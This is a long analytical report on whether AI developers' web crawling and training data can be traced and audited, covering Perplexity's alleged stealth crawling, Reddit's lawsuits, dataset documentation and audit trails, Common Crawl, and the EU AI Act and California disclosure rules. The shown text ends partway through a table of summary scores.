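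TollBit counts every request to an address forbidden by robots.txt as a bypass, whatever the operator has promised. That is a reasonable way to measure whether robots.txt works, but it doesn't establish evasion. When ChatGPT-User opens a forbidden page under its own name, for example, the publisher can identify and block it. In December 2025 OpenAI removed the promise that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, and its documentation now says the rules may not apply because a user starts the request. The early-2025 experiments, in which ChatGPT-User respected a full ban, are therefore out of date as a guide to its behavior. The AI search company Perplexity takes the same position as OpenAI about its own fetcher, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey robots.txt.

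OpenAI's position has some logic, since a person could open the same page in a browser, which never consults robots.txt. But publishers lose a visitor when the person reads the chatbot's answer instead of the page. Cloudflare argues that advertising on a page is a sign that its owner wanted human visitors. It announced that from 15 September 2026 it would by default block both training crawlers and user-triggered agents on pages with advertising, for sites newly joining its service.

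### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Some Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they banned its two declared crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them with firewall rules. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe Cloudflare's investigation in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare bought new domain names and put up websites that no search engine had indexed and no links led to. Each site's robots.txt banned all crawlers, and firewall rules blocked the ones Perplexity declares. When Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about the domains, it described their contents in detail.

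Perplexity appeared to use a disguised crawler to get around blocks. When a site blocked the declared crawler, Cloudflare's logs showed requests labelled as Chrome on a Mac, which came from addresses outside Perplexity's published list and moved between networks. Cloudflare put this disguised traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million a day from Perplexity's declared fetcher. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped. It also stopped when Cloudflare removed the ban from the file but served a block page.

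The test sites provide strong evidence only about who caused the requests. Because their addresses were new and unpublished, a request that followed a question to Perplexity almost certainly resulted from that question. Even if a contractor's machine fetched the page, it did so on Perplexity's behalf.

The daily totals are less certain. Cloudflare obtained them by recognising the crawler's fingerprint elsewhere, using machine learning and network signals that its post doesn't specify. Companies that rent browsers from the same cloud service can produce very similar traffic, so the totals could include requests made for other customers. Outsiders can't estimate how many without knowing which signals Cloudflare used.

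Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer called Cloudflare's report a "publicity stunt" that contained many misunderstandings, according to The Verge's *Cloudflare says Perplexity’s AI bots are ‘stealth crawling’ blocked sites*. Cloudflare did have a commercial interest in the issue. A month earlier it had started to let websites charge AI companies for crawling and to block AI crawlers by default, and it said in its post that customers of its bot-management service were already protected. However, the test needed only a new domain and a Perplexity account, so others could have repeated it at the time, though Cloudflare expected Perplexity's behaviour to change once the post appeared.

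Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity questions, and its systems fetched pages to answer them. When Cloudflare blocked the disguised crawler, Perplexity drew on other websites and its answers became vaguer, as one would expect from a system that fetches pages in response to questions. The test does not show whether Perplexity also kept the text for training.

### Reddit's evidence in court

Reddit sells access to its users' conversations to Google and OpenAI and has sued companies that it says took the same material without a licence. It sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited its site about 100,000 times, and its claims include breach of its user agreement and interference with its servers (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that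 it was really about copyright. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to state court.

The judge's order decides only which court hears Reddit's case against Anthropic. Parts of it read like a verdict, including a statement that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but the order relies on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits. No court has found that Anthropic scraped Reddit unlawfully. As with the pirated books in *Bartz*, some of Reddit's claims could succeed without proof that any post was used to train a model.

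The other lawsuit, filed in New York in October 2025, is against Perplexity and three firms that Reddit accuses of scraping, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that the three firms evaded Google's defences and copied Reddit's text from Google's search results without visiting Reddit. According to traffic counts that Reddit subpoenaed from Google, SerpApi made about 1.84 billion automated visits to results pages containing Reddit material in the first thirteen days of July 2025, Oxylabs made 781 million and AWMProxy made 482 million. The total is 3.1 billion, slightly more than the "almost three billion" in the complaint's introduction. The counts cover the scraping firms' traffic as a whole and don't show how much of it any customer, including Perplexity, ordered.

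To connect Perplexity to the scraping, Reddit published a test post that, it says, only Google's search engine could crawl and that was accessible nowhere else on the internet. Within hours, Perplexity's answers contained the post's contents. Reddit concludes that Perplexity, its co-defendants or both must have taken the text from Google's results. If Reddit set up the post as it describes, the test is strong evidence that the text came from Google's results, but it doesn't show who copied it. SerpApi's website listed Perplexity as a customer, so SerpApi could plausibly have supplied the text, but the listing doesn't prove that it did.

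The speed of the result is also evidence against training, since developers don't normally collect a post, train a model on it and release the model within hours. Reddit doesn't say that this happened. Its complaint describes a database of web text that Perplexity combines with another company's language model. The complaint also says Perplexity told Reddit in 2024 that it didn't train models on Reddit content.

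Perplexity argued that buying scraped data breaks no law and that a long "daisy chain" separates it from the alleged misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed most of Reddit's case against Perplexity and SerpApi to continue. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. According to *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the judge found it plausible that both companies had circumvented SearchGuard, Google's system for telling people from bots. US copyright law forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to protected works. The judge dismissed three other claims, including unfair competition.

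Under the ruling, disguising a crawler matters more legally than disobeying a site's instructions. In a case against OpenAI in December 2025, another New York judge held that ignoring robots.txt does not count as circumvention (Sookman, 2025). A log that shows a crawler ignoring a written request may therefore be much less useful to an American claimant than one that shows it defeating a barrier. The law is unsettled, though. Masnick (2026) reports that a California judge dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi, with permission to refile. He also objects that Reddit doesn't hold the copyright in its users' posts. On that point, Judge Engelmayer said the statute lets anyone injured by circumvention sue.

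In August 2026, SerpApi denied Reddit's main allegations and countersued under antitrust law. Its central charge is that since July 2024 Reddit has served Google a robots.txt that permits crawling and everyone else one that forbids it (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*). In July 2024, a consultant used Google's own testing tool to retrieve the version Google receives. This complicates an audit, because a robots.txt downloaded from a site or found in an archive may not be the version that a particular crawler received. The case was still pending in November 2026 (Law360, *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*).

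### From a log line to a model

To get from a request in a server log to the claim that company A trained model M on the page, an auditor needs five premises:

1. The request was automated.
2. It came from company A or from somebody working for A.
3. Company A kept the page.
4. Company A used the page for training, and not only to answer a user's question.
5. The page ended up in the training data of model M.

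| Evidence | 1. Automated | 2. Company A | 3. Kept | 4. Training | 5. Model M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot in the log, from an address OpenAI publishes | Yes | Yes | Likely | Likely, from its stated purpose | Open |
| ChatGPT-User in the log, from an address OpenAI publishes | Yes | Yes | Long enough for one answer | Open | Open |
| Cloudflare's closed test sites | Yes | Yes, possibly through a contractor | Long enough for one answer | Open | Open |
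| Reddit's test post, if the allegations are true | Yes | Perplexity received the text; the scraper is uncertain | For some hours at most, as far as the test shows | Open | Open |
| Google's counts of scraped results pages | Yes, by Google's account | Scraping firms only | Open | Open | Open |
| Many fast requests from household addresses | Probably | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The best evidence about training comes from crawlers that identify themselves. A publisher can learn both the company and the purpose from GPTBot's name, but neither from a disguised request. The tests that caught disguised fetching involved asking a chatbot a question and checking whether the answer contained a secret, so they are good at detecting live retrieval.

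Premise 1 is also becoming harder to establish. TollBit notes that AI browsers such as Perplexity's Comet, and scraping tools such as Firecrawl, appear in logs as Chrome, load advertisements and solve CAPTCHAs. Such a visitor may be a scraper, or a subscriber whose browser is reading an article aloud.

Reports often skip premise 4. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* describes SerpApi as selling scraped content to Perplexity to train its models, and Perlman (2026), in *Reddit Defends Data-Scraping Claims Against Perplexity*, writes that the defendants wanted to train the company's "answer engine". Both describe a complaint about retrieval as one about training. Totals for "AI bots" also mix the two. Fortune (2026) cites HUMAN Security's estimate that training crawlers make up 67.5 per cent of AI-driven traffic, a share that is shrinking. About a third of the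 traffic therefore has some other purpose, and a rise in the total may come entirely from chatbots looking things up.

AI companies also don't fully separate crawling for training from crawling for other purposes. OpenAI says it may use one crawl for both search and training if a site allows both crawlers. Liu and colleagues found that Meta used the same crawler names for training and for answering users' questions. They also note that a page fetched for a chat can enter a training set if the company later trains on its chat logs. A fetch on a user's behalf is therefore weak evidence of training, but it doesn't rule training out.

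Even fairly confident judgements about each premise leave the conclusion doubtful. If a court expert considers each of the five premises 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. For a single page, 80 per cent is also a high estimate for premise 5, since the Olmo 3 team kept only about one in eighty of the documents it started with.

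By the same arithmetic, if a developer collected 1,000 of a publisher's articles for training and each had a one-in-eighty chance of surviving the filters, the chance that none survived would be (79/80)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about three in a million. Real filters tend to keep or drop similar pages together, so the true chance is higher, but the publisher can still be far more confident that the model learned from the site than from any one article.

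The premises a claimant needs depend on the claim. Reddit's New York case is about getting past a barrier, so the first two matter most. A copyright claim over training also needs premises 3 and 4, and a claim about a particular product needs all five. Most of the evidence for the last three is in the developer's own files. In American courts, a log or a well-designed trap can therefore be most useful early on, when it helps a case survive dismissal so that the claimant can demand those files.

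## Dataset documentation and the records that would trace a text

A claimant would demand dataset documentation from a developer, among other files. This documentation is any written account of what a dataset contains, where the contents came from and what its makers did to them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes lineage, the record of sources, transformations and destinations, from provenance, which adds ownership, custody and rights. A developer can have complete lineage, with a web address for every page, and still not know whether anyone had permission to copy those pages.

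### Descriptions, licence records and event logs

The best-known format is the datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed that the people who make a dataset answer questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. It recommends that they read all the questions before collecting any data and answer each group when they reach that stage. Data cards, which Google researchers proposed in 2022, put similar information into a structured summary. In both formats the makers describe their own work, so the quality of the documentation depends on their honesty.

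Dataset makers tend to leave out the parts of the documentation that an auditor needs. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that the section on uses was the most complete, followed by motivation. Collection and processing were the least complete, and makers frequently gave no information there. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, adds that documentation often reconstructs an improvised process afterwards as a tidy sequence of steps. A datasheet written that way could describe the crawler's normal settings but omit the week when someone switched to a proxy service because a site had blocked the crawler.

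Licence and lineage records can correct some of these omissions, because outsiders can compile them. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit by legal and AI experts, traced the sources, licences and conditions of 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The audit found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70 per cent of datasets and had an error rate above 50 per cent in their licence labels. A developer who relied on those labels in good faith could easily have broken the licence terms.

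*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, later used the initiative's tools to select openly licensed datasets whose original sources were in the public domain. Checking the sources matters because anyone can attach an open licence to text that belongs to someone else. Experts can check a collection of fewer than two thousand curated datasets this way, but not billions of web pages.

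Another problem with web data is that owners refuse permission in many different places. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a collection of images and captions scraped from the web, and looked for refusals in places such as copyright notices, image metadata and watermarks. The samples flagged by each check overlapped very little. The study recommends that future releases name the web page each sample came from, so that others can run such checks.

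An audit trail differs from these documents because software and staff add to it as the work proceeds. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, call datasheets snapshots and propose a chronological log covering a model's whole life. For the main training run, it would record the sources, collection method and licences of each part of the corpus, the filtering rules, and the dataset versions used. It would also record who approved the run and any waiver that allowed a data source the usual rules would exclude. A waiver could be especially useful in court, since it shows that someone knew about a problem.

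The log uses hashes to make tampering visible. A hash is a short code computed from some data, and any change to the data produces a different code. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

hash(n) = SHA-256(entry n, hash(n − 1))

If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one that entry 41 relies on, and an auditor who recomputes the chain finds the break. But the log's owner could edit entry 40 and recompute every later hash, or delete the most recent entries. An auditor would notice only if somebody outside the company held a recent hash, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies can anchor the log to an external timestamping service. Hashes also cannot reveal events that were never logged. So far, the researchers' prototype registers a dataset's version, origin and number of rows, but it does not record a web crawl.

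### Which record answers which question

If the newspaper whose robots.txt forbids AI crawlers gets a court order for a developer's files, the first useful file is the crawl record. Web archives keep such records in a shared format defined in *The WARC Format 1.0*, a standard from the IIPC, a consortium of national libraries and the Internet Archive. A WARC record of a captured page must include the page's address and the time, to the second, when the capture began, and should include everything the server sent back. A companion record can preserve the crawler's request, including its user-agent, and another can identify the page where the crawler found the link.

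The format requires much less information about who made the request. The IP address in a page's record belongs to the server the crawler contacted, which here is the newspaper's own. A separate descriptive record has fields for the crawler operator's name, its machine's IP address and its robots.txt policy, but all of them are optional. Filling them in would not expose a residential proxy, because the machine's address field describes the computer that wrote the file, while the newspaper's log shows the address of the household whose television relayed the request.

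An auditor can still compare the two records by page and time. Suppose the newspaper's log shows three requests for the article on one day, and the auditor allows the clocks to differ by up to five seconds either way. A random capture time that day would match one of the requests with a probability of about 3 × 11 / 86,400, or 0.04 per cent. One match is therefore good evidence that a log line and a file belong to the same visit, and matches on hundreds of articles would leave little doubt, even if every request came from a different household.

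If the developer bought the text, the next document to check is the purchase contract. It names the seller and usually includes a promise that the seller had the right to supply the data. That promise may decide who pays damages, but it is not evidence that the newspaper agreed to anything. Unless the data came with a list of web addresses, the contract doesn't even show that the article was included.

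The filter log shows what happened to the article after the developer obtained it. A good log records the reason for each removal and, for duplicates, the copy that was kept, which may be a repost.

Finally, the auditor needs the exact version of the dataset that went into the training run. Developers change their data often, so an article in the March version may be missing from the June version used to train the model in dispute.

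| Record | Presence | Source | Collection path | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl record | Only that the crawler's operator had a copy | Address and time | User-agent, and the operator if someone filled in the field; not the proxy | robots.txt as fetched, if the crawler saved it |
| Purchase contract | Only with a list of the contents | The seller | Who may hold the request records | The seller's promise |
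| Filter log | Whether this copy survived | Which duplicate stayed | No | Which opt-outs the developer applied |
| Dataset version linked to a training run | Yes, for that model | Yes, if addresses are still attached | No | No |

### How the collection path gets lost

The collection path is the easiest of the four to lose. A firm that sells scraped text may not pass on its request records. The trade may be large. Tobitt (2026), in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*, puts the content market that deceptive bots fuel at $1 billion. According to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*, the New York Times and several regional newspapers have accused Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine, of being a "dealer" that sells scraped news to the leading AI companies as training data. If the accusation is correct, the AI companies' records would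 begin with a delivery from Brave, and the newspapers would have to ask Brave how it got the articles.

Copying and renaming public datasets has a similar effect. Meta's 2023 paper on its first LLaMA model listed a collection called Books3 among the training data. The name does not identify the source, but Books3 was part of an older public corpus, the Pile, whose own paper identified Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site, as the source of the books. Readers could discover the origin because both groups had published a description and Meta had kept the old name. If Meta had renamed the collection or merged it with other books, readers could not have traced it beyond Meta.

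Rewritten text is even harder to trace. If a developer has one model paraphrase web pages and trains another on the result, the paraphrase may keep the article's facts and structure but not its sentences. Fan and colleagues found reposts by searching for shared runs of fifty tokens, which would miss the paraphrase. The WARC format has a record type for converted text, with a recommended link back to the original, so keeping the connection is technically simple, but a training pipeline has no such link unless its builders add one. Text that a model generates freely may have no original to link to, even if the model learned the subject from the newspaper.

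### Common Crawl

Common Crawl is the best case for tracing a web page because it publishes its crawl records. The non-profit has archived the web since 2007. Its crawler, CCBot, identifies itself, and its archives contain the full response from each server. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes an archive of 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, fetched between 7 and 20 August. The archive also includes separate files for the robots.txt files that CCBot received and for failed requests.

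These files let anyone trace a page. *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* lists the columns of the archive's index, which give each page's address, fetch time, archive file name and position in that file. The newspaper could look up its article, read the stored copy and then check what its robots.txt contained when CCBot visited. It would learn the source, the collection path and part of the answer about permission, but not which AI companies had downloaded the archive or whether any of them kept the article.

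A developer can supply that link by naming the archive versions it used, because the same page can be in several versions under different rules. About a third of the addresses in the August archive were new, so CCBot had visited the other two thirds before, perhaps before the owner added a ban. The newspaper may also have corrected the article between visits. The length of the stored text can vary too, since Common Crawl cut off pages at one mebibyte (about a million bytes) before March 2025 and now cuts them off at five. A developer that names the August archive, "CC-MAIN-2026-34", instead of just saying "web data" identifies one copy of the article and one robots.txt file.

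Common Crawl's openness has also exposed it to criticism. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* recounts an investigation by Alex Reisner that The Atlantic published on 4 November 2025. Reisner reported that the archives hold millions of paywalled news articles, and that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others could train on them. The Atlantic also accused Common Crawl of lying to publishers about its activities.

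Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2025), replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* that CCBot does not go behind paywalls, log in to websites or use any method to evade restrictions, and that it obeys robots.txt. His denial and Reisner's finding can both be largely accurate, because on many news sites the server sends the whole article to every visitor and a script in the browser then hides it from people without a subscription. A crawler that saves the page without running the script gets the full text without taking any extra step. Whether that counts as going behind a paywall depends on how the phrase is defined, but the stored page would show an auditor what the server sent.

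Publishers including The New York Times had asked Common Crawl to remove their articles, but The Atlantic found them still available. Skrenta explained that nobody can edit the archive files without breaking their integrity, so Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. A search result of "no captures" reflects how Common Crawl generates its indices, he wrote, "not what is stored internally". An empty search result therefore isn't evidence that an article is missing from the archive, and an auditor has to open the archive files to check. A developer who downloaded those files before a removal request still has them.

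Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that CNN, NBC and USA Today were among 20 publishers that had opted out of Common Crawl's archive by April 2026. Their trade group, the News/Media Alliance, wants Common Crawl to use its opt-out registry, a public list of sites that have opted out, to warn users that unauthorised use of those sites' content breaches its terms. A Mozilla Foundation study suggests that Common Crawl could require AI developers to state when they have used its data. That rule would help auditors more than a warning, because it would create a public record of which companies used the archive.

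### Developers that publish their training data

A few developers document enough for outsiders to do much of the audit themselves. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both the training data and the training recipe for its Olmo models. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre did much the same for Apertus, released in 2025, and applied sites' later robots.txt bans to pages from older crawls. The French company Pleias trained its models on Common Corpus, a public collection of text that is out of copyright or under a permissive licence.

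Anyone can search an open corpus for a sentence or a web address, which is impossible with a closed one. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match an Olmo model's answer word for word. Reisner turned Books3 into a searchable database in 2023, which let authors look up their own titles. Fan and colleagues could search their corpus for text from nytimes.com only because it was public.

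An outsider can come close to answering all four questions about an article that came through Common Crawl. The article's address in the published corpus leads to the archive version, which leads to the stored page, the time of the visit and the robots.txt file. These records leave only the legal part of the permission question open.

Publishing a corpus doesn't remove the reposts in it or correct a licence from someone who had no right to grant it. Outsiders also have to trust that the published data is what trained the model, unless the developer lets them replay the training steps, as Donaghy and colleagues did with their small model.

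These projects show that full documentation is feasible, at least for developers who want to be open, but they aren't evidence of what a company with something to hide would record.

### When the audited company writes the record

Almost every document described here comes from the party under audit or from its suppliers. The developer writes the datasheet, keeps the filter log and decides which events enter the audit trail. It also writes the public summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires. A company that collected pages through proxies could leave that crawl out of its records, and the remaining documents would still be consistent with one another. This is the completeness problem, the difficulty of proving that a developer disclosed all its training data.

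Defenders of documentation can reply that a company that puts a specific false statement in its records risks liability for the statement itself, in addition to any liability for copying. According to Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, lawyers for Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, are examining whether Common Crawl's assurances to publishers amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. Common Crawl's director denies misleading anyone, and no court has considered the question.

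The reply also depends on other people holding evidence that could contradict the record, and they often do. The publisher has its server log, the seller has its own copy of the contract, and Common Crawl's index is public. Former employees may know about crawls that are missing from the files. A false claim that a crawler never visited a site is therefore risky, particularly if the developer has to repeat it under oath. A developer could also publish a cryptographic commitment, such as a hash of the dataset, so that nobody could replace the data undetected after a dispute began.

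The threat of contradiction deters false statements much better when they are precise than when they are vague. The Atlantic could test Common Crawl's assurances because it could open the archive. The description "publicly available sources" is hard to prove false because it covers nearly everything a crawler can reach. Precise statements also help people who want to sue. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times cited Common Crawl's 60 per cent share of GPT-3's training mix, a figure OpenAI had published. Orr observes that copyright suits have given developers a reason to reveal less about their data.

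A lawyer concerned only with a developer's liability might therefore recommend vague records over false or detailed ones, unless a law requires detail or the developer bears the burden of proof, as in *Bartz*.

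## What disclosure laws require and what developers publish

Two laws now require developers to publish some detail about their training data. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, including the large language models behind chatbots, since August 2025. A California statute has applied to generative AI since January 2026. The EU rules are more specific and are the only ones that deal with crawlers.

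Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider, meaning anyone who places a model on the EU market, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. This includes providers of free open-source models. Providers must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The template and the rules for filling it in are in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary is due when a model reaches the market, but providers have until August 2027 for models that were already there before 2 August 2025. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty with fines since 2 August 2026.

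According to the Act's preamble, a summary should be "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed", so that rights holders can enforce their rights and developers can keep their trade secrets. Most of the template's omissions result from this compromise.

### The EU template, field by field

A provider first identifies itself and the model, and states when it last collected training data. It then selects a size band for each kind of data. The bands for text are fewer than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion (a ten-thousandfold range), and more than 10 trillion. Maynard compared published summaries in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* and found Google's Gemini 3 Pro in the same top band as SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion weights. Providers don't have to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

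The main part of the template divides the data by source. The provider must name and link to each large public dataset. A public dataset is one that anyone can download free of charge, and it counts as large if, after filtering, it exceeds 3 per cent of all the public data of the same kind that the provider used. Smaller datasets need only a general description, so a developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave a dataset of 290 billion tokens unnamed, equivalent to nearly three million books of 100,000 tokens each. The rules forbid splitting a dataset to get it under the threshold.

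Providers can disclose less about private datasets. If they licensed the data from rights holders, they only confirm that such licences exist and tick the types of data covered, because the rights holders know about their own contracts. For private datasets from anyone else, such as data brokers, the provider names the datasets only if they are already publicly known. Otherwise it describes the type of data, the nature of the content and the languages in general terms.

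The most detailed fields concern data that the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, crawled from the web. The provider must name the crawlers, state their purpose, give the first and last month of collection, and describe the kinds of websites they visited. It must also describe the crawlers' behaviour, for example whether they respect robots.txt, paywalls, passwords and CAPTCHAs.

Finally, the provider must list the top 10 per cent of the domains it crawled and used for training, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The scope of this rule caused confusion, according to MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. The ranking favours large sites, so a national newspaper with a big archive would probably make the list if a crawler had copied it, but a poet's site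 with thirty pages would not. The list also shows only the main part of an address, such as example.com, so artists whose pages sit under a hosting service's address would find only the service's name. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped and trained on a domain that is not on the list.

Other fields cover user data, synthetic data and anything else, such as scanned books. A provider that trained on another model's output must name that model if it is on the market. If it isn't, the provider must describe that model's training data in general terms where rights holders need the information, or where leaving it out would circumvent the rest of the template. So in principle, a developer can't hide a collection of articles by having an in-house model rewrite them.

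The disclosure duty covers training but not retrieval. A developer's summary would therefore not have to mention the disguised fetching that Cloudflare and Reddit tried to document unless the developer also trained on the fetched text.

### The copyright policy and the Code of Practice

Article 53(1)(c) separately requires providers to have a copyright policy that sets out how they identify and respect opt-outs from the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining. The template has a field for these measures, including any taken by third parties that supplied datasets, and another for how the provider removed illegal content.

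The provider must also state whether it has signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission released in July 2025. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and not to bypass technical barriers such as paywalls. A signatory whose crawler ignores a publisher's ban breaks a public commitment, even in a country where robots.txt has no legal force. But companies can choose which chapters to sign, and *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the one on security. *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind*, from the economic think tank Bruegel, objects that the code's vague wording lets developers give only a brief narrative of their data sources and leaves the AI Office a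 great deal of discretion.

The AI Office may verify that a provider has filled in the template correctly and demand corrections, but the Commission states that the Office will not check whether specific content went into a model. A newspaper that wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular article has to ask the developer, try mediation or go to court.

### Text bought from a scraping firm

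The template treats the same newspaper article very differently depending on how the developer got it.

| How the article reached the developer | Part of the template | What a truthful summary would show |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own crawler copied it | Crawled data | The crawler's name and behaviour, the collection period, and the newspaper's domain if it is in the top 10 per cent |
| A scraping firm collected it to the developer's order, through residential proxies | Crawled data, collected on the provider's behalf | The same, including whether the firm's crawler respected robots.txt; there is no separate field for proxies |
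| The developer bought a finished dataset from the scraping firm | Private datasets from third parties | Text, the general nature of the content, and its language; a name only if the dataset is publicly known |
| The developer downloaded Common Crawl | Public datasets | The name of the archive and a link, but not the newspaper's domain |
| The developer's crawler copied a repost | Crawled data | The reposting site's domain, if it is in the top 10 per cent |

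Disclosure therefore depends heavily on whether the developer ordered a crawl or bought a finished dataset. When a dataset fits more than one category, the provider reports it only in the most relevant one. A developer that sends a scraping firm a list of addresses is having pages crawled on its behalf and should name the large domains. If the firm had already collected the same pages and sells them as a package, the developer needs only one sentence, which could truthfully describe English-language news and reference text, some of it under copyright. That sentence would satisfy the template without revealing the seller, the proxies or the newspaper's refusal.

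The use of proxies might still show up in the template's field on opt-outs, which covers measures taken by data suppliers. A developer that asked its supplier and learned that the crawler ignored robots.txt couldn't truthfully report that the supplier honoured opt-outs, but one that never asked could perhaps just describe what the contract promises. The template thus gives developers a reason not to ask their suppliers many questions.

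### California's twelve categories

California's law, Assembly Bill 2013, became California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 3111*. It requires the developer of any generative AI system released since 2022 and available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets. The summary must cover at least twelve matters:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
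3. the number of data points, which may be a range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer purchased or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. any cleaning or other modification, and its purpose
10. the period of collection
11. the dates when the developer first used the datasets
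12. the use of synthetic data

The law exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and military systems available only to federal bodies. It doesn't mention crawlers, domains or robots.txt. For bought text, its wording goes further than the EU template, because a developer has to give the sources or owners of datasets, with no exception for names that aren't public. On a strict reading, a developer that bought the newspaper's articles from a scraping firm would have to name the firm.

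Developers can also read the duty much more loosely. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators replaced a heavier requirement to describe each dataset with a "high-level summary", partly because a developer's selection of data might itself be proprietary. A developer might therefore publish a single list of sources without indicating who supplied which dataset, although the firm says this arguably defeats the law's purpose. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism or provisions on trade secrets.

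OpenAI's disclosure shows how little developers have published in practice. It lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Orr observes that it gives copyright holders no explicit information about whether their own work is included.

### xAI's challenge

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and posted a limited disclosure of its own the next day. In its complaint, the company argued that training datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*. It asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have suspended the law until the case ended.

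On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains his reasoning. xAI had argued that forcing it to disclose trade secrets amounts to taking private property without compensation. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but found the complaint too abstract. xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way, and it had conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap.

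xAI came closer with its free speech argument. American courts usually apply a very strict test when a government forces a company to publish something. They apply a looser one to commercial speech, which includes information that helps people decide whether to buy or use a product. The judge found that the law probably belongs in that category, since it helps the public to compare AI models. Even so, xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the order, because the record did not yet show whether the law demands more disclosure than it needs to. A possibility is not enough for an injunction. The judge also rejected xAI's objection that "dataset" is too vague a term, noting that the company used it freely in its own complaint.

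xAI appealed, and in May it told the appeals court that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that factual information for consumers is "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the brief). The appeal was still under way at the end of October. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts fear a ruling could weaken other disclosure laws too, even if xAI loses.

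### How the published summaries score

Blankvoort and Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz developed a method for grading the EU summaries. They broke the template into 242 items. For each item, an assessor gives 1 for sufficient information, 0.5 for partly sufficient and 0 for insufficient, then weights the result by the item's importance. The method averages these results into a transparency score, which combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness score, which combines accessibility and comprehension. The averages exclude items that don't apply.

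In January 2026 the researchers searched for summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They could assess only five documents:

| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
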